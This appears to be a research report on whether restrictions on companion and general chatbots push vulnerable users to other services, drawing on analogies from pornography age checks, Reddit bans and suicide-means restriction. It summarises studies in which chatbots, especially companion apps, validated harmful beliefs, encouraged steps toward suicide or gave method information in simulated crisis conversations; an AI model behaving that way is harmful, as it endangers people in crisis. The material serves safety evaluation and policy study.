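In the summer of 2026, people who wanted GPT-4o could still use it through OpenAI's API, without ChatGPT's system-layer safeguards, so they did not necessarily have to switch to a competitor.

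### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI's ban is closer to the safeguards that other companies are considering, because the company imposed it on minors for their safety. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. It would first limit them to two hours a day and then lower the limit over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Blake and colleagues cite an average of 75 minutes a day across all users, so the first limit probably affected only the heaviest users.

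Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the company gave selected teenagers among those heavy users a grace period of several weeks, with an hour a day to talk to characters they already knew. Minors could also keep using the platform to make videos, stories and streams, according to advice for parents from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

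At most 2 million of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users had said they were under 18, and the company could apply the ban to them immediately. Applying it to other minors depended on the new age checks. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) quotes Megan Garcia, who sued the company after her son's suicide, as saying that its age verification was "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work.

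In the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, the social media commentator Matt Navarra said the company would have to keep its platform engaging enough to stop teenagers from moving to less safe alternatives. Character.ai's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected that "some users will churn", or leave, according to Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*.

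#### Teenagers who stopped, or wanted to

Some teenagers welcomed the ban. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes a Reddit user who identified as a teenager and was angry about the ban but "also so happy", because it might finally end their addiction. Another user under 18 called it disappointing but right, because people their age were getting addicted.

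Other users were distraught. One wrote that they had cried for days, and another had used the app for comfort when they couldn't talk to friends or a therapist, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Olga Lopez, 13, said she was losing the memories she had with her chatbots.

A few comments picked out by journalists cannot show which reaction was more common, or what these teenagers did afterwards. Someone who was glad to stop may have soon started again. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Character.AI's Reddit forum in which attached users described withdrawal and relapse. A teenager who is grieving may also recover within two weeks and never open another companion app.

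A narrower restriction might have kept more users. Namvarpour and colleagues found users who supported banning sexual content for minors but objected to also losing emotional support and creative play. If the restriction had covered only sexual content, a teenager who mainly wanted comfort would have had less reason to look for another app.

#### Smaller companion sites

The clearest evidence that users look elsewhere comes from developers who tried to profit from it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that after the ban, Reddit threads filled with teenagers asking for alternatives, and developers of small companion sites went there to recruit them. The reporters interviewed four developers and reviewed dozens of these sites, many of which asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box.

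| Site | What its developer told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
|---|---|
| HereHaven, launched January 2026 | He was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI; core users were about 16 to 25 |
| Seewa AI, launched March 2026 | Nearly 400 users; he promoted it on Discord and kept a list of over 40 Reddit pages |
| OpenCharacter | Users arrived "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities; 100,000 users in all |
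| AICHIKI | Stronger age verification would only drive users away; the stated minimum age had risen from 13 to 16 |

These claims come from developers who are promoting their sites and so have a reason to exaggerate. OpenCharacter collected no data on age, so it is unknown how many of its 100,000 users were minors. Even if all of them had come from Character.AI, they would amount to only 0.5% of its monthly users. But these are just four of the dozens of small sites, and the Bureau reports that some users went to the big uncensored platforms instead.

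The Bureau also cites an estimate that people in the UK make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to 110 companion sites, so teenagers who want an alternative have plenty to choose from. Researchers would need to compare visits before and after November 2025, preferably by age, to find out whether teenagers moved to these sites because of the ban.

#### What traffic and forum data can add

Public web traffic figures do not show where the teenagers went. Jones cites estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic analysis company, that 52% of Character.AI's US web visitors from August to October 2025 were aged 18 to 24, compared with 26% of ChatGPT's. Similarweb does not report under-18s separately, and these figures end before the ban.

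Berkane and colleagues studied two general forums for teenagers instead of companion forums, so that their sample could include casual users and sceptics. They identified 1,489 relevant posts, of which 996 named a platform. Character.AI appeared in 62% of these, ChatGPT in 28%, Janitor AI in 2.6% and PolyBuzz in 2%. The last two are companion apps that a teenager might choose as a replacement.

Many teenagers could have moved despite these low percentages. The posts, from January 2023 to July 2026, cover almost three years before the ban and less than eight months after it, so a late rise in mentions of Janitor AI could be hidden in the total. The researchers plan to release the posts' identifiers, which would let others compare posts from before and after the ban. Even then, a post complaining about the loss of Character.AI would count as a mention of Character.AI, though its writer might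 already be using something else.

Later departures from Character.AI are even harder to interpret. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of angry posts and five Reddit forums devoted to finding alternatives or resisting the company's changes. But users were complaining about advertisements, usage limits, the removal of popular models, new filters and age verification all at once, and an adult who left because of the advertisements was not reacting to a safeguard for minors.

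Character.AI would have to find the minors who stayed under a false age to count them, and any it found would lose their chats. This group was probably large before the ban, but it is unclear how many remained afterwards.

### China's rules on human-like AI services

In China, several companies restricted companion chatbots within a few weeks of each other. On 10 April 2026, five state agencies issued rules, which took effect on 15 July, for services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules forbid companies from inducing harmful emotional dependence and ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. They also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a way for users to copy their chat histories.

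The rules do not ban virtual partners for adults, but everyone lost access to user-made characters on three large general-purpose chatbots. Apps built for companionship stayed open. Yuan and colleagues compiled these changes from company notices and news reports.

| Service | What changed | Arrangements for users |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Closed its feature for AI characters on 30 June | Advice to copy conversations beforehand |
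| Doubao (ByteDance) | Closed its characters on 15 July | Access to old conversations until 15 October; the notice suggested Maoxiang for creating new characters |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Closed its characters by 15 July | Advice to export conversations beforehand |
| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Stayed open | Blocks for minors and two-hour reminders |
| Xingye | Stayed open | For minors: fewer characters, a guardian's details and no access from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
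| Zhumengdao | Stayed open | Stronger protection for minors and a review of existing content |

Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing does not prove the rules caused any particular closure. Some users suspected the companies of commercial motives, such as moving people from a free product to one that made money.

The researchers analysed users' reactions in 89 discussions, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, on the Chinese social network RedNote. Some users kept their old account in case the company restored their companion. Others moved their companion to an app that was still open, often describing the new app as a shelter or a new home. A third group tried to rebuild the companion through an API or on their own computer, although one person who was advised to do this replied that they did not own a computer.

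Others uninstalled the app, cancelled their subscriptions or vowed never to buy from the company again. One user wrote about saying goodbye to the companion and relying on themselves from then on, while commenters urged continued protest.

Loyalty kept some people from moving. Doubao users argued over whether going to Maoxiang, which has the same owner, would betray the original companion or reward the company that had taken it away. Some called those who moved traitors. These concerns probably matter less to people who want information or a quick reply than to people who regard the chatbot as a partner.

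Many users did more than one of these things. One user, unhappy with a companion after moving it, began trying characters made by other people but kept checking whether the companion remembered their history. Whether this person counts as having moved, stopped or waited depends on when a researcher asks. A diversion share measured a week after a restriction could be quite different from one measured after six months.

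The researchers' search terms also favoured people who tried to save a companion. They included the Chinese for "chat-history export" and "AI agent revival", and the names of two apps that remained open. Someone who deleted Doubao without much regret would rarely have written a post containing any of these. The researchers then sampled 120 posts, but 31 had disappeared by the time they collected the discussions. Losses were heaviest among posts from after the closures, where 14 of 34 were gone, and those posts were the most likely to show where people ended up.

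Yuan and colleagues say that their data cannot show how common each response was. ByteDance owns both Doubao, which closed its characters, and Maoxiang, which did not, so it may be able to count how many affected users opened a Maoxiang account in the following weeks. That count would be only a partial answer, because it would miss anyone who went to a competitor.

### From individual accounts to a diversion share

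These studies show that after a restriction some people move elsewhere, some work around it and some stop, but none estimates the share who do each.

Forum posts can badly distort estimates of how many users move to another chatbot and how many stop. Suppose 10,000 people lose a companion chatbot, and 2,000 of them move to another while 8,000 stop. If 10% of those who move write about it on a forum and 1% of those who stop do, a researcher will find 200 people who moved and 80 who stopped. People who moved would then make up 71% of the writers but only 20% of those affected.

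Forums probably overstate how many people move openly in search of a lost companion, but they probably also understate how many quietly evade a restriction. A 15-year-old who still uses Character.AI under a false birthdate has good reason not to say so on the site's main Reddit forum, which company staff help to moderate. Someone who has moved to a model on their own computer for privacy may not discuss it in public either.

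Traffic data do not depend on who chooses to write, but they do not show why people visit another site. EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out* cites figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower on the sites people visit after ChatGPT. Claude received 2.1% of these visits over six months and 3.2% in the most recent 30 days. Some of those visitors may have been switching for good, but others may have wanted a second opinion. The figures are not tied to any restriction and cannot be used to identify at-risk users.

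Many people already use several chatbots. Suppose that 30% of the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI were using another companion app a month later. If 20% of the teenagers would have been using one anyway, the restriction diverted only 10%. To estimate how many would have used one anyway, a researcher needs a comparison group, such as 18-year-olds who kept their access.

The number of users who switch to another chatbot can overstate how much of their chatbot use continues. Based on Similarweb's figures, the average US visitor to Character.AI's website spent about 470 minutes a month there, compared with about 80 for ChatGPT's. A teenager who switched from Character.AI to ChatGPT, and used each as much as its average visitor, would count as diverted but would spend about five-sixths less time with a chatbot. A teenager who switched to another companion app might spend as much time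 as before.

Even an accurate diversion share for companion users might not apply to people in crisis. The participants in *Large Language Lovers* wanted to keep a particular character, with its memories and its way of talking, and a new chatbot could only approximate it. A person with suicidal thoughts who receives a helpline number instead of the expected reply may have no such attachment, and could type the same message into another chatbot within a minute. But they may also have little energy to look for another one, and might call the helpline, contact a friend, or close the app and tell nobody.

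People can usually keep talking to ChatGPT after safety routing or a crisis banner, so fewer may feel the need to leave than after losing a companion chatbot. Companion users and people in crisis overlap, since some teenagers used Character.AI for comfort when they could not reach a therapist, but none of the studies follows those teenagers separately after the ban.

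## What have restrictions outside AI shown about substitution?

No study of chatbot users gives a diversion share, but researchers have measured how people responded to other restrictions, from age checks on pornography sites to barriers on bridges. Some of this research allows a rough estimate of how much substitution offset a restriction's effect. If a restriction cuts visits to one site by 100 and causes visits to its rivals to rise by 30, substitution has offset 30% of the drop.

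### Age checks on pornography sites

On 1 January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with more than a third pornographic content to verify that visitors were adults. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws of this kind, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld the one in Texas.

The two largest sites reacted differently. Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana but blocked visitors from almost every other state that passed a law requiring age checks. Its main rival, a Czech company, ignored the laws, so people could use its site as before.

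In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google searches to estimate where people went after age-verification laws took effect. To estimate what would have happened without the laws, they used a method called synthetic control. It combines the search histories of states without a law into an artificial comparison that closely tracks a given state before its law takes effect. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of the law.

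In the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for its rival rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be elsewhere, rose by 23.6%. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and repeated the analysis with other methods and dates, which gave 800 estimates for each search term. At least 98% of the estimates for the two sites pointed in the predicted direction, as did 81% of those for VPNs. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports the same changes.

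Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as its rival, so its 51% fall was a larger change in the number of searches than its rival's 48.1% rise. For every 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for its rival before a law, there would be about 147 and 148 afterwards. Pornhub would lose 153 searches and its rival would gain 48, so substitution would undo just under a third of the drop.

The true share could be higher, because the two sites account for only about 40% of the market and some people probably moved to smaller ones. Someone using a VPN may also appear to be searching from another state, which would make Pornhub's loss look larger than it was. But these figures measure searches rather than visits, and companies that complied have reported losing 80% or more of their traffic. If Pornhub lost 80% and its rival gained no more than in the example, substitution would offset only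 20% of that loss.

More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first month. People may have kept using VPNs after that, since they need to find one only once. In Louisiana, VPN searches rose sharply but soon faded, with no clear increase over the whole period. Pornhub had stayed open there, and visitors could prove that they were adults without revealing who they were. In most of the other states, Pornhub blocked all visitors. One state is weak evidence, but people may have less reason to evade a check they can pass than a complete block.

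Google's data do not include age, so they cannot show whether the laws kept out the minors they were meant to protect. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that minors are especially good at using VPNs, so the laws may hinder adults more than they stop minors. Its analysis also relies on Google searches, so it cannot test this. Minors might just as easily have given up more often than adults, who could pass the age check in Louisiana.

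### Communities that Reddit banned

In 2015, Reddit closed a forum devoted to mocking fat people and another devoted to racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed about 25,500 of the two forums' regular users. It matched each one with a similar user from related forums that had stayed open, to separate the effect of the ban from other changes on Reddit.

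After the ban, 21% of the fat-shaming forum's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. The users who stayed posted about as often as their matches did, but their use of hateful words fell by at least 80%. The other forums they moved into showed no significant increase in hate speech. Substitution within Reddit therefore seems to have undone very little of the ban's effect.

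The researchers acknowledge that the behaviour may have moved to other websites, from which they had no data. Counting the users who left Reddit would not show whether it had, because someone can behave well on Reddit and post abuse elsewhere. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) cites research showing that bans lead some users to become active on both mainstream and fringe platforms.

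*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two other communities that moved to new websites. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", or involuntary celibates, men who believe their looks condemn them to rejection. Reddit banned the incel forum in November 2017 and stopped most members of the Trump forum from posting in February 2020. Each forum's leaders created a replacement site and encouraged members to move there. The researchers compared activity in the 120 days before and after each move.

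| Change relative to the average before the move | Trump supporters | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | Down 55% | Down 73% |
| Daily posts per active user | Up 31% | Up 123% |
| Share of toxic posts, among those about the community's usual targets | Up 42% | No significant change |

Posting on the new sites reached about 45% of the Trump forum's earlier volume and 27% of the incel forum's. These shares are probably minimums, since members could also have gone to other sites or other parts of Reddit.

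Posts per user rose mainly because less active members did not follow their communities to the new sites. To check whether the bans had provoked the most committed members into posting more, the researchers looked for people who had kept the same username, and found 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels. On average, these Trump supporters posted about 43% less than before, and the incels about 31% less. Both groups had been unusually active from the start. The Trump supporters among them had averaged 127 posts on Reddit, compared with 37 for all the forum's users.

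The tone among the Trump supporters changed partly because the same people wrote differently. Those with matching usernames on both sites had a share of toxic posts about a third higher on the new one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest this happened because Reddit's moderators were no longer there to remove such posts. The matched incels did not become significantly more toxic by the same measure, although their language was somewhat more hostile.

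If the 42% increase applied to all the Trump supporters' posts, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about 36%, because there were far fewer posts overall. Whether this makes the ban a success depends on what the remaining posts lead to. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it is unclear whether halving a community's activity is desirable if each user becomes 10% more toxic.

Other bans have had worse results. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) lists earlier studies in which banned users became more toxic on the social network Gab or several times more active on the messaging service Telegram. Influencers, however, need their audience to follow them, even though they can open an account elsewhere within minutes. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers* found that banning them reduced the overall attention they received online.

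### Words that Instagram blocked

Instagram restricted tags that people used to promote eating disorders, and some users responded by changing the spelling. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) summarises research in which Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

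This comparison does not establish the further claim in the university's headline that banning words "makes it worse". The people who were most unwell may also have been the most determined to keep posting, so their posts would have been more alarming however they spelled the words. Following the same people before and after the restriction, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did on Reddit, would help distinguish these explanations.

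Users could keep their accounts and audience by changing a few letters in a restricted term, so they had little reason to move to another platform. Some companion-app users adopt codewords in a similar way. Researchers can count only the spellings they know about, which makes it hard to estimate how much of the restriction's effect these changes undo.

Chancellor suggested that Instagram keep the tags searchable and show links to support organisations before the posts. People who could still find the posts would have less reason to change a tag's spelling, and they would see the links. A crisis banner on a chatbot works similarly because it offers help without ending the conversation.

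### Access to means of suicide

Research on suicide prevention provides the strongest reason to think that a restriction can save lives even when alternatives exist. In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain replaced the gas supplied to homes with a much less poisonous kind, mainly for economic reasons. Deaths from domestic gas almost disappeared, and total suicides in England and Wales also fell substantially. Some people turned to other means, but not enough to offset the fall.

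One reason is that an intense suicidal crisis often passes within hours or minutes. Someone who cannot act at the worst moment may no longer want to act by the time another means is available. People may also have one plan in mind and not replace it when it becomes impossible. Those who do turn to something else may survive, because some means are less likely to be fatal than others.

The share of people who substitute can be larger than the share of the benefit that substitution undoes, because some people who substitute survive. Suppose a restriction keeps 100 people from using a means that would have killed them. If 40 of them turn to another means and half of those survive, 20 die and 80 live. In this case, 40% of the people substituted, but this undid only 20% of the benefit.

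Follow-up research found that most people whom other people had stopped from attempting suicide at a well-known American bridge did not later die by suicide, which shows that being stopped usually does more than postpone a death. The research may exaggerate how many lives a barrier would save, because people who are stopped may differ from those who are not. For instance, they may have hesitated long enough for somebody to intervene.

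Displacement does sometimes occur. After Toronto installed a barrier on one bridge, suicides there nearly stopped, but suicides by the same method did not fall across the city at first. They did fall over the following decade, without a corresponding rise in suicides by other means. Anyone evaluating only the first few years would have concluded that the barrier had just shifted suicides to other places. Any one site also usually accounts for few suicides, so a few years of citywide data may be too little to show a real effect.

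A barrier blocks access to something lethal, but a chatbot restriction blocks a conversation that may be making the crisis worse, making no difference or keeping the person company until it passes. Even if nobody moved to another chatbot, a restriction might not reduce deaths as reliably as a barrier does.

### Gambling self-exclusion

In gambling, people often choose the restriction themselves. Someone who wants to stop can ask a casino or betting company to bar them for a set period. Some countries, including Britain and Sweden, have national registers that apply to every licensed online operator, so a person only has to sign up once.

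Many people who exclude themselves from gambling say they gamble less afterwards, but a sizeable minority still gamble. They may go to a venue that fails to recognise them, switch to a form of gambling that the exclusion does not cover, or use an unlicensed foreign website. A national register blocks the nearest alternatives but cannot block unlicensed foreign websites.

These reports do not provide a reliable estimate of how much of self-exclusion's benefit is lost to substitution. People usually exclude themselves when their gambling is particularly bad and they have already decided to change. Some would have cut down anyway, so not all of the improvement is due to exclusion. Those who relapsed may also be less willing to answer researchers' questions.

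Gambling self-exclusion shows that people can evade a restriction they wanted. A person may sign up when calm and look for a way around it late at night. Similarly, a chatbot user could choose a protective setting while well and try to get around it in a crisis. Chatbots have no equivalent of a national self-exclusion register.

### What makes people switch, and does it apply to chatbots?

#### How much effort it takes

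The pornography laws suggest that some people won't switch even when an alternative is easy to reach. Pornhub's rival was easy to find through a search and didn't ask for proof of age, yet its gain was only about a third of Pornhub's loss. VPNs and smaller sites may account for more of the loss, but some people probably stopped looking.

Switching to another chatbot takes similarly little effort, so restricting one could send many users to another. A person in crisis may lack the energy to switch, but may then also lack the energy to look for help.

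The effort of avoiding a safeguard matters only if the person wants to avoid it. Louisiana's experience with VPNs fits the expectation that a crisis banner, which lets the conversation continue, will drive away fewer users than a ban on open-ended chat.

#### How close the alternative is

An alternative is close if it offers most of what the person had before. Pornhub's rival is a close alternative because the two websites are very similar. An online community is harder to replace because its members have to move too. The Trump and incel communities lost more than half of their activity even though their leaders organised the move.

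*Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) makes a similar point about Voat, a Reddit-like site with looser rules. When Reddit banned the fat-shaming forum in 2015, Voat was very small, and the new arrivals crashed its servers. By 2018, when Reddit banned QAnon conspiracy theory forums, Voat had grown and already had several QAnon communities. The state of Voat when users arrived may have mattered as much as who those users were.

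Chatbots resemble pornography sites more than Reddit forums in that a private conversation with a chatbot does not depend on other users. But the chatbot a user switches to may have its own safeguards, which Pornhub's rival did not. For example, a person who leaves ChatGPT because of a crisis banner may see another one in Claude.

Complaints and requests for alternatives do not reliably show how many people move elsewhere. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) compared several interventions by Reddit and found that discussion of moving to Voat did not always match activity there.

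#### How long the crisis lasts

In an acute crisis, whether a restriction helps depends largely on whether finding an alternative takes longer than the danger lasts. A person who has to travel to another place may feel differently on arrival. But another chatbot is available within a minute or two, and even a short crisis may last much longer, so the delay alone will rarely protect anyone who is determined to keep talking.

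A restriction on one chatbot can therefore interrupt a crisis mainly by discouraging the person from trying another. Suppose 100 people leave a chatbot during a crisis and 40 of them look for another. If finding one takes two minutes, nearly all 40 may reach it while still in danger. If it took three days, many of the 40 might no longer be in crisis by then. The search time would not affect the 60 who never looked.

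An eating disorder or a delusion can last for months, so even a long delay would offer limited protection. An age check that holds for a week may keep a teenager off a chatbot during one acute crisis, but most of the illness would still be ahead. The evidence from suicide prevention therefore applies best to short crises.

Switching can also be temporary. Lang and colleagues note that when a forced sale threatened TikTok in the United States, more than 3 million of its users moved to apps such as RedNote within two days, but only briefly. Even a brief move may matter for a person in crisis, because the most dangerous period may be over before they return.

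#### How attached the person is

People who care more about what they have lost should be more willing to look for a replacement. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compares communities that moved from Reddit to Voat and notes that members of conspiracy communities tend to be more engaged than other users. *No Easy Way Out* cites a finding that about half of QAnon users moved to another site, Poal, after Voat shut down.

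Attachment may explain QAnon's resilience, but so may Voat, which was larger and better prepared when QAnon's followers arrived than when the fat-shaming community did. Being active beforehand also does not guarantee the same activity afterwards. Among the Trump supporters with matching usernames, the 25% who had posted most on Reddit cut their posting to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the least active 25% roughly doubled theirs. Some of this change is probably chance, because people selected for an unusually busy period tend to be less busy later.

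Users of companion chatbots probably have the strongest attachment of any chatbot users, so they may be the most likely to move to another service. *No Easy Way Out* argues that independent forums are more resilient partly because their administrators can keep backups and restore the content. Companion users who have saved their old chats are in a similar position, although the saved text cannot restore the model.

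People in crisis may have no such attachment. A restriction is more likely to help them if a friend or a helpline is available when they leave the chatbot.

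## Are vulnerable users safer on a mainstream chatbot than where they would go instead?

A person who leaves ChatGPT because of a restriction may not call a helpline or a friend. They may open another chatbot, and if that one handles suicidal thoughts worse, the restriction may have hurt them. The *safer-venue argument* claims that restricting mainstream chatbots can hurt vulnerable users in this way. It has three premises:

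1. Restricting a mainstream chatbot makes some vulnerable users leave.
2. The chatbots they go to are worse for them.
3. If the mainstream chatbot had been less restricted, these users would have stayed and been at lower risk.

Some companion users left ChatGPT after restrictions, although nobody knows what share. Researchers have tested the second premise by holding the same conversations with different chatbots. The third premise is harder to test because it concerns a version of the product that the company did not offer.

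Even if all three premises are true of some users, the restriction could still do more good than harm, because most people might stay and benefit from it. A company has reason to consider the harm to users who leave, but that harm may or may not be large enough to justify removing the restriction.

### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Several people have made parts of the argument. The commentator Matt Navarra relied on the first two premises when he warned that Character.AI's teenage users might move to less safe alternatives. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide, comes closer to the third. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), she writes that she would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, but only if OpenAI can train it not to encourage or assist suicide. However, she compares ChatGPT with talking to nobody rather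 than with a worse chatbot.

Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, assume that young people will keep using chatbots for their mental health and want companies to design for that. They think open-ended conversations that imitate therapy can reinforce risk and dependency, and they do not defend unrestricted chat.

The psychiatrist Allen Frances, quoted by Freedenthal, argues that chatbots "should be contraindicated for suicidal patients" because their tendency to validate can strengthen self-destructive thoughts. If he is right, ChatGPT's advantage over a companion app doesn't justify keeping a suicidal person on ChatGPT. Common Sense Media takes a similar view of teenagers using ChatGPT.

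These people disagree partly because they have different alternatives in mind. Someone with a therapist and a friend who is awake may do better to close the app, but someone with neither may open Replika instead. *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice*, in Psychiatric News, reports that more than half of the US adolescents who use chatbots this way tell nobody that they do. Some of these teenagers may still discuss their problems with other people, but others may have told only the chatbot.

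### Crisis conversations on companion apps and general chatbots

The most detailed comparison is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The researchers held 960 simulated conversations with eight chatbots, using the public versions of six products. Three of the eight were Character.AI characters.

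A language model played six invented people: a 13-year-old girl, a 17-year-old boy, a 19-year-old man, a 26-year-old woman, a 42-year-old man and a 68-year-old widow. Each had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one actively planning suicide. Every chatbot had ten 20-turn conversations with each version, for a total of 120 conversations per chatbot.

Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then checked the replies for nine harmful behaviours (red flags), such as validating a harmful belief, and seven protective ones, such as referring the person to help. A single reply could receive several flags.

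| Chatbot | Red flags per conversation: suicidal thoughts | Red flags per conversation: planning | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 15 | 20 | 87% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 11 | 21 | 85% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12 | 18 | 93% |
| Replika | 6 | 18 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 15 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 4 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 | 17% |
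| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 10% |

The companion chatbots averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. Grok accounts for much of the general chatbots' average, and the other three averaged fewer than 3. Every Grok conversation in which the simulated person was planning suicide had at least five red flags.

The second premise therefore depends on where a person goes. By this measure, someone who left ChatGPT for Grok, as two of Lee and colleagues' interviewees did with their AI companions, would be much worse off, but someone who left for Claude would not. A teenager who left Character.AI for ChatGPT would probably be better off, so the argument supports keeping teenagers on Character.AI only if enough of them would otherwise go somewhere worse.

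#### How the red flags differ

Grok's total is close to Replika's, but the mix of flags is different. In planning conversations, two-thirds of Grok's flags were for replacing professional care or other people. The three most directly dangerous behaviours are glorifying suicide, encouraging steps towards it and giving information about methods. Together, these appeared about 4.6 times per planning conversation on the companion chatbots, 1.3 times on Grok, 0.9 on Gemini, 0.3 on Claude and almost never on GPT-5.5.

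Grok's ranking also depends partly on a disputed category, replacing professional care. Two of the six experts who reviewed the definitions for Liao and colleagues disagreed with that one. The researchers then revised their definitions, but a judge using a narrower definition might have given Grok a noticeably lower total.

Recognising the danger did not prevent harmful replies. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 83% of them had five or more red flags. The Character.AI characters fully recognised it in 62 to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts but in only 17 to 28% of those about planning, when recognition mattered most. Claude's rate also fell, from 100% to 77%, while GPT-5.5's stayed near 100%.

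Referrals differed even more. In conversations about suicidal thoughts, the companion chatbots pointed the person to crisis help 5% of the time, compared with 83% for the general chatbots. In conversations about planning suicide, the rates were 18% and 97%.

#### Why red flags are not harm rates

Three times as many red flags does not mean three times as many deaths or injuries. The users were simulated, and no study has established how the number of flags relates to what a person does next. One reply that supports a plan may matter more than ten that fail to mention a doctor. A real person may also stop after the second bad reply, whereas the simulated users continued for all 20 turns.

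The companion results come from only two products. On Character.AI, the researchers deliberately chose a hostile bully from among tens of millions of characters. The personas sometimes wrote in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, which some models may handle better than others. The judge came from the same company as GPT-5.5, but that cannot explain why Claude's totals were similarly low. The judge may also be more sensitive to explicit talk of planning, which could account for part of the increase between the two stages.

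#### An earlier comparison with human judges

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, used human judges and covered more companion apps. It tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 of them companions. A researcher posed as a teenager and had three conversations with each chatbot, one each about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot each came from.

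| What the chatbot did | General chatbots | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 83% | 22% |
| Responded with empathy | 93% | 42% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

The companion chatbots rated lower even on empathy, which people might most expect from a chatbot designed to be a friend. Similarly, Liao and colleagues found that companion chatbots listened without judgement only 60% as often as general ones in conversations about suicidal thoughts.

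One conversation per scenario is too few to judge any single chatbot reliably, and the products have changed since early 2025. But the two studies used different judges and scenarios and found the same large gap. The real gap could be wider for some users, because Brewster and colleagues left out pornographic chatbots, and some users went to uncensored platforms after Character.AI's ban.

General chatbots still gave no referral in about a quarter of the conversations, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies how people interact with AI, told the magazine that it was not yet clear whether the average teenager was at risk or the upsetting examples were extreme exceptions. Common Sense Media (2025) found that all the platforms it tested missed clear signs of mental health crises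 and were easily distracted by other details.

### Would a less restricted chatbot have kept them safer?

Even a large gap between ChatGPT and Replika does not establish the third premise. Liao and colleagues tested ChatGPT with its safeguards in place, but the argument is about a version with fewer. If the safeguards produced the good replies, a less restricted ChatGPT might keep more users but give them worse replies.

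If OpenAI removed a safeguard, the harm would depend on which one. Transluce's comparison of apps and APIs suggests that a reply's quality comes mostly from the model's training, so ChatGPT might answer much as it does now without its alerts or age checks. But its users would lose the chance that an alert brings a parent or friend to help. Weakening the training would be riskier, because it could affect every reply.

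GPT-4o shows how the third premise can fail. Some people left ChatGPT because they lost access to that model, and OpenAI might have kept them by continuing to offer it. But in Transluce's simulations, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and mania far more often than the newest models did. By 2026, a user with delusions would probably have been safer switching to one of those newer models than staying with GPT-4o.

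Some evidence suggests that talking to a mainstream chatbot helps people. Speaking of Suicide cites a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. But by December 2025, public reports had linked 11 suicides to chatbot use since March 2023. Neither figure gives a rate of benefit or harm among vulnerable users. Surveys miss people who died, and news reports rarely cover crises that passed without incident.

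### What happens when a companion is cut off

A restriction can also cause distress before the user goes anywhere else. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's access to an AI companion. They include Replika's removal of erotic role-play, Soulmate's closure, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors and ChatGPT's safety routing.

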